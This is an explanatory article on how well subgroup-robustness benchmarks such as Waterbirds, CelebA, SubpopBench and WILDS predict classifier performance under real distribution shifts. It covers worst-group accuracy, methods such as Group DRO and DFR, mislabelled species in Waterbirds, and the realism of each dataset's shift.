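# How far subgroup-robustness benchmarks such as Waterbirds predict performance under real distribution shifts

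## What is a subgroup-robustness benchmark?

A subgroup-robustness benchmark is a dataset for testing whether a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or comments into classes, works on every subgroup of its data and not only on average. Each example is labeled with its correct class and another property, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. The classifier's score is its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Researchers built these datasets because classifiers with high average accuracy often fail on rare or atypical cases.

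The best-known subgroup-robustness benchmark is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land and water, and researchers have since tested many methods on it. They disagree about how well good results on Waterbirds predict a classifier's performance in a new region, hospital or population.

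### Groups, attributes and shortcuts

The class label is what the classifier has to predict. In Waterbirds, it is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. An attribute is any other property of the example, which in Waterbirds is the type of background. A subgroup, or group, is usually a combination of a class label and an attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background type. Some datasets define groups by the attribute alone, such as satellite images grouped by continent.

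In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. This is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A classifier could use only the background and still be right 95% of the time on this data. An attribute that a classifier uses in this way is called a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also calls this reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner.

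Shortcuts occur even in data that nobody has manipulated. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. The model had been using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these appeared in different proportions in men's and women's X-rays. Once researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

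Ordinary training does nothing to discourage shortcuts. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it picks the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Each group counts toward this average in proportion to its size. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 1.2%.

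### Why the worst group stands in for every shift

Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$: all the landbird-on-water pictures one might meet, say. The training data are then a mixture of groups with weights $\alpha_g$, and the data the classifier meets later are a mixture of the same groups with other weights $\beta_g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, put it this way:

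$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g \qquad\qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one. A change from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ is a subpopulation shift.

Nobody knows $\beta$ in advance, so a cautious designer wants a classifier that does well whatever $\beta$ turns out to be. Let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ on group $g$. Its expected loss on the target data is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on that one group. The worst possible $\beta$ therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and guarding against every $\beta$ comes down to

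$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f)$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from the fact that a linear program reaches its optimum at a corner, and each corner of the set of possible group weights puts all the weight on one group. The same argument covers accuracy if the loss counts mistakes, so the number to report is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

Take an invented test of 1,000 bird photographs, mixed roughly as in the training data, and a classifier that leans on the background.

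| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 200 | 192 | 96% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 955 | 95.5% |

Average accuracy is 95.5% and worst-group accuracy is 60%. If the four groups were equally common, the same classifier's average accuracy would be just under 84%. A second classifier that is right 93% of the time in every group would average 93% under any mixture. Someone choosing by average accuracy on the original mixture would still pick the first classifier, which misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land.

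The invented numbers are close to real ones. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is sex, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so the published average weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data instead of counting every test photograph equally.

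Minimising the worst-group loss guards against mixtures of groups that may never occur. In the example above, this protection lowers average accuracy by two and a half points, even though a bird classifier is unlikely to be used where every bird is a waterbird on land. The trade-off is easier to justify when the groups are people, because the worst-group score then matters in its own right as the accuracy that the worst-served group gets.

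The argument also assumes that the $P_g$ stay the same and only their proportions change, which may not be true of real data. If "land" meant bamboo forest in training and means a car park later, the contents of the group have changed and the guarantee no longer holds. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, therefore separates subpopulation shift from domain generalisation, in which the test data come from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. Some of its datasets combine the two. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the regions are the same in training and testing, but the test images come from later years.

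### The methods under comparison

Most of the comparisons between benchmarks involve a handful of methods, each of which tries to raise worst-group accuracy above what ERM achieves.

Resampling draws examples from small groups more often, or discards examples from large ones, until the groups are equal in size. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on each example by a factor that is larger for smaller groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried balancing by class and by group; only the latter needs attribute labels. Equalising the groups in Waterbirds by discarding examples leaves only 56 photographs in each of the four groups and removes more than 4,500.

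Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, directly minimises the worst-group loss. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each example's effect on the network by its group's weight. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, leaving no loss to reduce in any group, so the method needs strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early) to make a difference.

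Group DRO can reach a different solution from reweighting, though the two methods may look similar. For non-convex loss functions, which include those of neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed choice of weights results in a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is a method for training data whose attributes nobody has labelled. It first trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. This relies on the first model having learned the shortcut and little else, so that its mistakes are mostly birds on the wrong background.

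Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on a different diagnosis, that a network trained on Waterbirds with ERM has learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight in its final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that such a network had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. DFR therefore keeps the features and fits a new last layer on a small set of held-out data with equal numbers from each group.

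Classifier retraining (CRT) is older and comes from work on datasets in which some classes have thousands of examples and others only a few. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) also freezes the features and trains a new last layer, but on the original training data, sampled so that each class is equally likely. CRT remains a common starting point in that field, and *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) presents a recent variation.

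These methods differ a good deal in the labels they require. Validation data are held-out examples that researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | To choose among runs |
| Resampling or reweighting by class | None (class labels only) | To choose among runs |
| Resampling or reweighting by group | Every example | To choose among runs |
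| Group DRO | Every example | To choose among runs |
| JTT | None | To choose the length of the first stage and the number of repeats |
| DFR | None | To fit the last layer and set its regularisation |
| CRT | None (class labels only) | To choose among runs |

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that use group labels in training (Group DRO), those that use them only in validation (JTT and DFR) and unsupervised ones, including ERM. The term "unsupervised" is not entirely accurate, because in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues every method, including ERM, relied on a validation set with attribute labels to pick the best run. DFR depends on those labels more than the others do because it trains on the labelled validation data, and the size of the smallest group limits how much balanced data it can use. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies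 in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) objects that so few examples poorly represent the variety within a small group, and that each additional spurious attribute worsens the problem by making the groups even smaller.

Yang and colleagues ran their comparison under three conditions: with attribute labels in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither. They report the last by default, as the hardest and most realistic. Without attribute labels, methods that use groups have to use classes instead, so "Group DRO" in those results minimises the loss of the worst class. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different numbers for the same method on the same dataset.

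### Four basic shifts

Subpopulation shifts do not all have the same cause. Yang and colleagues split each input $x$ into core features, which really do indicate the class (the shape of the bill, perhaps), and attributes $a$, which do not. Bayes' theorem then breaks the probability of class $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

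They assume the first factor is stable. Problems arise from the second, which concerns the attribute, or the third, which is how common the class is.

A spurious correlation makes the second factor large for one class in training but not in testing. If most training photographs of cats show them on sofas and most of dogs show them in parks, a model is likely to classify a dog on a sofa as a cat.

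Attribute imbalance means that one value of the attribute is much rarer than another in the training data, in every class. For example, an app that checks moles might be trained on photographs that are nearly all of pale skin, with the same share of dangerous moles at every skin tone. Skin tone then doesn't help predict whether a mole is dangerous, so the app can't use it as a shortcut, but it has few examples of dark skin to learn from.

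In class imbalance, the third factor is uneven, with some classes much more common than others. A bank may have one fraudulent payment among thousands of legitimate ones, so a fraud detector that never raises an alarm would almost always be right.

In attribute generalisation, some value of the attribute never occurs in training but appears in use, as when a system trained to read road signs only from summer photographs is used in winter. In terms of the mixture, $\alpha_g$ is zero and $\beta_g$ is not. Group DRO, resampling and reweighting cannot give such a group more weight, because it has no training examples. This would not count as subpopulation shift under the definitions of Koh and colleagues, because they require every test group to appear in training.

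Real datasets usually mix several of these. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under the first three.

### Degrees of realism

Benchmarks also differ in where the shift comes from. In a semi-synthetic dataset, researchers create the shift by altering or combining real examples to produce a chosen correlation. Examples include Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, whose handwritten digits are tinted so that colour correlates with the label.

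To make a curated natural dataset, researchers leave the examples unaltered but choose which ones go into training and which into testing. BREEDS, for example, divides the categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so that a classifier trains on some kinds of animal within a class and is tested on others.

In a naturally occurring shift, the data are divided by differences that already exist in the application, such as hospital, camera, country or year. In FMoW, a standard model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa.

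Artificial shifts are useful because they isolate one cause at a time and let researchers control how many examples each group has. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set only because they generated the images themselves; for CelebA, they were limited to the blond men already in the dataset. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but warn that a classifier robust to a synthetic shift may not be robust to the shifts it encounters in use.

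Some benchmarks do not fit neatly into one category. CXRMultisite consists of unaltered chest X-rays from two hospitals, and the hospital an image comes from is the kind of attribute that causes problems in practice. But its creators selected the images so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Yang and colleagues call the resulting correlation semi-synthetic.

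## How was Waterbirds made, and what errors does it contain?

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing photo collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photos of 200 species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of scenes sorted by type.

### From CUB to Waterbirds

The first step in making Waterbirds was to sort the species into two classes. The waterbirds are the species they counted as seabirds (gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, albatrosses, fulmars, auklets, puffins, cormorants, pelicans and frigatebirds) or as waterfowl (mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird. The classes are based on the kind of bird rather than where it lives, so the belted kingfisher counts as a landbird even though it dives for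 fish.

They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training data they put 95% of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. This plants one shortcut, where real data may hold several. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list the resulting counts:

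| Training group | Photographs | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 5% |

Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split into training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. Because the dataset is small, they put half of each class on land and half on water in the validation and test sets. About 280 of the roughly 1,200 validation photographs show waterbirds. At the training proportions, only about 14 of those would be on land, and a single extra mistake would lower that group's accuracy by seven points. An even split raises the number to about 140. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in both sets because they balanced only the backgrounds within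 each class.

The even split makes measurement steadier, but it also makes Waterbirds easier than most applications, where the validation set would normally come from the same skewed data as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Methods that train on the validation data, such as DFR, benefit further because the validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

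The pairing of birds with scenes is partly random. Sagawa and colleagues published the script that generated the images, but warned that running it again will not recreate the exact dataset because the random seed differs. Researchers who want comparable results therefore download the finished files, including any errors in them.

### Extra birds and wrong labels

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found two kinds of error in the Waterbirds files while testing MaskTune, a training method that hides the parts of each image a network relies on most, so that the network has to learn from the rest.

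Some of the Places scenes already had birds in them, so pasting in a landbird can produce an image labeled "landbird" that also shows a waterbird. A classifier that answers "waterbird" is then counted wrong, even though the image contains one. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed these images by hand.

They also found landbirds labeled as waterbirds and attributed the errors to similar species names. Jo and colleagues name the three species: Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark. The pewee is a flycatcher, the towhee is a large sparrow, and the meadowlark lives in grassland.

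All three names contain the letters "tern", in "Western" or "Eastern", so a script that looked for terns by searching species names for those letters would have labelled all three birds as waterbirds. This explanation is an inference, but the full list of species supports it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists all the CUB species with land and water labels for a later dataset. Twelve of the names contain "tern": seven terns, two other waterbirds (Western Gull and Western Grebe), and the three mislabelled landbirds. No other landbird on the list has a water label.

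The three mislabelled species are a small share of the 200 in the dataset, but a larger share of the smaller class, the 46 species labelled as waterbirds. If the species are about equally common, one "waterbird" in fifteen is really a landbird, including about four of the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would then score only about 93% on that group in the test set. A network can score higher by reproducing the errors, which it can learn because the same species are mislabelled in training.

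### How much the corrections change

After both repairs, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. Some of the difference may come from changes in training rather than the corrected data, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took the 60% from the earlier paper and retrained ERM only on the corrected images. They give the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the learning rate for their other benchmarks, but not for Waterbirds.

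ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training choices. Sagawa and colleagues got the 60% by training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 300 epochs from pretrained weights. Worst-group accuracy was 6.7% when they stopped after one epoch and 21.3% when they used a much stronger penalty on large parameters, though average accuracy stayed above 93% both times. A network constrained in these ways cannot fit every training example, and with ERM it fails on the rare ones first. After one epoch, it classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly.

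The table shows these results beside later ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses both methods as baselines for a new way of removing shortcuts. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Source | Version of Waterbirds | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 300 epochs | Original | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty | Original | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, one epoch | Original | 6.7% | 86.0% |
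| Jo and colleagues | Original | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| Alavi | Original | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Labels corrected, images removed | 80.8% | 89.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | Labels corrected | Not reported | 94.1% |

ERM reaches 74.1% in Alavi's experiments without any correction, and the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in 2022 reached 73.8%. Compared with those results, the corrected data raise ERM's accuracy by about seven points rather than twenty-one. If one test "waterbird" in fifteen has the wrong label, correcting the test labels can change the group's accuracy by at most about seven points. Any further change has to come from cleaner training data, the removal of pictures with extra birds, or the training setup. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these effects for ERM.

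The evidence is better for Group DRO. When Jo and colleagues corrected the three species' labels, its worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is larger than the differences the benchmark is supposed to detect. On the original labels, the five methods in their comparison that train with group labels all scored between 89.2% and 90.8%. Their own method led Group DRO by 0.2 points on those labels and by 1.0 point on the corrected ones.

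They noticed the problem when Group DRO scored 91.7% on a harder version of Waterbirds they had built, a point better than on the ordinary version. In the harder version, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, so Group DRO should have done worse. It did better because they had fixed the labels while building the harder version, and the ordinary one still had the errors. Once the ordinary version was corrected too, Group DRO scored 94.1% on it, which means the change of species lowered its score by 2.4 points. This is the most worrying of the results for anyone using Waterbirds to study distribution shift, since mislabelling three species was enough to hide that drop.

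The corrections may also shrink the apparent benefit of group labels. Jo and colleagues report a gap of 28 points between ERM and Group DRO on the original data. On the corrected data of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, the gap is 8.5 points, though their Group DRO result varied by about three points between runs. The two papers used different setups, and Group DRO scored lower on the corrected data (89.3%) than Jo and colleagues report on the uncorrected data (90.6%). The size of the gap on clean data is still uncertain, but there is good reason to doubt that it is as large as in the original paper.

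### Who still uses the uncorrected version?

The wrong labels had spread well before anyone reported them. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes a task of telling 36 kinds of seabird from 36 kinds of landbird. Its list of seabirds includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood-Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, which are all landbirds.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put their corrected files online in 2022, but the original remains the usual choice. Jo and colleagues knew about the errors but used the original labels for their main comparison of ten methods, and reran only Group DRO and their own method on corrected ones. A practical reason to use the original is that earlier papers report their scores on it, and scores on corrected data cannot be fairly compared with those. Alavi (November 2026) also compares methods on the original version.

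The error does a different kind of harm in the dataset that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026. They study ways of correcting individual answers from multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. They asked such models whether the bird in a CUB photograph was a land bird or a water bird, kept the photographs where the answer disagreed with the label, and then edited the model to give the labelled answer. Their list labels all three landbirds "water", so a model that correctly answered "land" for a meadowlark was counted as wrong and edited to answer "water". Choosing photographs by disagreement probably also makes these species more common in the new dataset than in CUB, because models that are better at identifying birds will disagree with a wrong label more often.

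A copy of Waterbirds is also available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Its description explains in detail the 95% match between bird type and background in the training set, as well as the balanced test set, but has no warning about the three species or the extra birds.

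## Which realistic datasets are used, and how realistic are they?

Yang and colleagues compare methods on SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets that includes Waterbirds, and describe all 12 as "real-world". That label overstates the realism of Waterbirds, whose images show cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds such as forests. The other 11 datasets use real photographs, texts or medical records as training data, but in several of them researchers created the shift by choosing which examples to keep.

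Koh and colleagues judge realism separately for the data, the task and the shift. Data are realistic if a working system would receive something similar. A task is realistic if somebody needs the answer and the metric reflects success in that use. A shift is realistic if training and test data differ as they would in practice. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night is not a realistic shift, because any serious driving dataset would include both. CelebA's data are realistic, but its task of detecting blond hair probably is not, since few people, if any, would need the answer.

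The table lists the main datasets. The counts for all but FMoW and PovertyMap come from SubpopBench.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Groups | Smallest training group | Arranged by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background, unlabelled | None defined | – | Test objects pasted onto new backgrounds |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | None labelled | None defined | – | Different subclasses in training and test |
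| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | 6 contexts, such as grass or water | 360 | 0 | Rare combinations removed from training |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 4 | 196 | Images selected by background |
| CelebA | Blond or not | "Male" label | 4 | 1,387 | Choice of task and attribute |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation | 6 | 1,521 | Groups added to an existing dataset |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 8 identities mentioned | 16 | 1,003 | Some identities merged or dropped |
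| MIMIC-CXR | Healthy or not, from X-ray | Race and gender | 12 | 7,846 | Race reduced to three categories |
| CheXpert | Healthy or not, from X-ray | Race and gender | 12 | 506 | Race reduced to three categories |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 4 | 574 | Correlation created by subsampling |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | Gender | 4 | 676 | Notes reduced to word statistics |
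| FMoW | 62 land uses | Region | 5 | Africa and Oceania have the fewest images | Cut-off years and regions |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of a village | Urban or rural | 2 | – | Countries divided at random |

### Photographs with a chosen split

ImageNetBG is the closest of these to Waterbirds. Researchers train a classifier to recognize nine kinds of object in ordinary photographs, then test it on images in which each object's background comes from another photograph. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that ERM did about equally well on every group in ImageNetBG. The standard deviation of its accuracy across groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

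Living17 belongs to *BREEDS*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, which tests classifiers on subclasses that were absent from training. For example, a classifier might learn "bear" from brown bears and then have to recognise polar bears. The researchers also had people attempt the task to check that it was possible.

NICO++ shows the same objects in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. If a combination of object and context had fewer than 75 images, Yang and colleagues removed it from the training set and kept its images for validation and testing. The zero in the table is therefore a result of their choice, which is sensible because rare combinations are the most likely to be missing from real training data. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses a different version of the dataset, rearranged so that context correlates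 with class.

MetaShift is a way of making datasets from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. In SubpopBench's version, cats are mostly indoors and dogs are mostly outdoors. That version has 2,276 training images, while the "MetaShift" in *SAGE* (2026), which tests a method for generating extra training images, has 1,024. Scores on the two are not comparable.

The correlation in CelebA occurs naturally. The dataset has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and few of the men are blond. Researchers chose hair colour as the class and "Male" as the attribute. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) consider CelebA and Waterbirds too simple, because each has two classes and a single shortcut that is easy to learn. They built an alternative, SpuCoAnimals, by selecting images from ImageNet to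 give four classes and two spurious correlations. It is harder, but the selection makes it less natural than CelebA.

### The objection to CelebA's gender label

CelebA's "Male" label could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) assumes it refers to gender expression, and adds that none of the three is binary. A professional labelling company supplied the labels, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) point out that the label records how a person looked to somebody else, and that the documentation gives little information about who did the labelling, how they settled unclear cases or how consistent they were.

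*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) acknowledges that predicting "male" or "female" from a photograph lends legitimacy to a binary view of gender and can hurt trans and non-binary people who do not fit it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that systems that rely on perceived gender can also misgender people. It still used binary labels, on the grounds that appearance is a poor guide to non-binary identity and that current automatic methods rarely assign a non-binary label. Human labellers rarely assign one either, and under 1% of their gender labels in one dataset were "nonbinary".

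In CelebA scores, "blond men" means blond people whom an unknown labeller took for men. Make-up may have influenced that judgement, since Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between the "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" labels. A classifier can use the same visual cues as a shortcut, so CelebA still works as a test of shortcut learning. However, it is much weaker evidence about whether a classifier works equally well for men and women, and it provides no evidence about non-binary people.

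### Text

Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman built MultiNLI in 2017 as a broad test of whether programs understand sentences. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the program has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Later studies of subgroups split the pairs by whether they contain negation, because words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. This imbalance arose by accident, because people wrote the second sentences to fit a required label, and a quick way to contradict a statement is to negate it.

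Papers can therefore divide the same dataset into different groups. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which is about tuning language models' prompts, groups MultiNLI by genre, so its worst group is a type of writing.

CivilComments has a more useful task, flagging toxic comments on online articles. The attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White), regardless of who wrote it. Some identities were already associated with toxicity in the data, but Koh and colleagues merged several small identity categories into "LGBTQ" and "other religions" and dropped psychiatric illness for lack of examples. They also tripled the test set to make worst-group accuracy more reliable.

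Training and test comments come from different articles but from the same platform, and most date from a single year. The two sets differ little except in how they are scored. ERM correctly classified 92.2% of test comments overall and 56.0% in the worst group.

CivilComments also has several versions. Yang and colleagues cite the WILDS split, which has 133,782 test comments, but list only 71,854. Their figure equals the sum of the 16 group sizes in WILDS, so they must count a comment once for each identity it mentions and leave out comments that mention none. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* replaces the eight identities with a single label for whether a comment mentions any of them.

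Progress on CivilComments has been slow. Group DRO reached 70.0% accuracy on the worst group in the original WILDS experiments, and the highest figure in Bell and colleagues' later comparison was 72.5%. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, reports 72.1% for DFR on a network where ERM scored 55.7%. Changing the prompt has not helped either. The best prompt in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* raised the worst group's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) by 0.013 on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. That is less than the 0.024 gain expected by chance from picking the best of that many prompts.

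### Clinical data

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are archives of chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Stanford University's medical centre, respectively. SubpopBench uses both for the same task, deciding whether an X-ray shows any illness. It groups patients by the answer, their gender and their race category (White, Black or Other).

The patients and the imbalances between them are real, but the split is a weakness because Yang and colleagues divided each archive at random. A classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR is therefore tested on images from the same hospital and scanners, with the same mix of patients. Worst-group accuracy on these datasets is a fair measure of how well a model works for different patients at one hospital, but it isn't evidence of how well the model would work at another.

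CXRMultisite merges MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, so its images do come from two hospitals, but its creators made the link between hospital and pneumonia by subsampling. The published description appears to have the sources reversed. It says most healthy patients come from CheXpert, but the largest group has 299,089 training images, more than the roughly 223,000 in all of CheXpert. That group almost certainly consists of healthy patients from MIMIC-CXR.

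MIMICNotes probably has the most realistic task in SubpopBench, which is to use the notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether the patient will die. Yang and colleagues used gender as the attribute, following earlier work that had found different error rates between demographic groups. The input is much less realistic than the task, because the model receives only a measure of how heavily each note uses 5,000 common terms, while a clinician or a current language model would work with the notes themselves.

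### WILDS and its criteria

Several datasets in WILDS separate training from test data by hospital, country or year, but none in SubpopBench does. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The classifier is trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from another. ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. In iWildCam, the test photographs come from wildlife cameras in new places, and in Amazon, the test reviews come from new customers.

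Koh and colleagues had three criteria for including a dataset:

1. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance.
2. The split and the metric had to reflect a real use, which they worked out with specialists in each field.
3. The problem had to be solvable in principle, so the training data come from several sources and carry labels for them, giving a method something to learn from.

Because of the first criterion, WILDS contains only shifts known to reduce performance, so results on it cannot show how often real shifts do so. Koh and colleagues tried many other real shifts and left them out, often because performance dropped little. For example, sentiment classifiers lost only modest accuracy on many of the shifts tested between product categories, periods and users in Amazon and Yelp reviews. A model trained on records of New York police stops did much worse for some racial groups,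 but training specifically on those groups did not help, so the shift was not the cause.

### FMoW, a shift that nobody staged

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) has satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. The task is to classify each image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall, a road bridge or a school. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, the validation set has images from 2013 to 2015, and the test set has 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. The test locations do not appear in training. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in both the training and test sets, but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the rest.

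The shift comes from what people built and demolished between the earlier and later images. The researchers chose the cut-off years and the regions, and shrank the images to a standard size. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that the official scoring also leaves out a small category of images called "Other".

FMoW is best known for the gap between the Americas, at 55.7%, and Africa, at 32.3%. These figures are the shares of test images from 2016 onwards that a network trained with ERM assigned to the right one of the 62 categories, averaged over three training runs. (Koh and colleagues' opening illustration has 55.3% and 32.8%, from a slightly different set of runs.) The same network's accuracy on images from before 2013, also at new locations, was quite different:

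| Region | Test images before 2013 | Test images from 2016 on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |

Africa was one of the two best-performing regions on the older images. It fell behind only on images newer than the training data, so the small number of African training images cannot fully explain the gap. Oceania also had few training images, yet it performed best in both periods.

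When Koh and colleagues trained a second network on the same number of images, half of them from after 2013, its accuracy on the worst region rose to 48.6%, so the newer images are not just harder. They did not establish why accuracy falls so much in Africa, but they suggest that the continent may have changed more over the period. African images also show a different mix of land uses, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A new satellite sensor came into service in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping when it arrived.

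In Waterbirds only the proportions of the groups shift, but here the contents of the African group seem to have changed too. Group DRO, which used years as its groups here, did no better than ERM.

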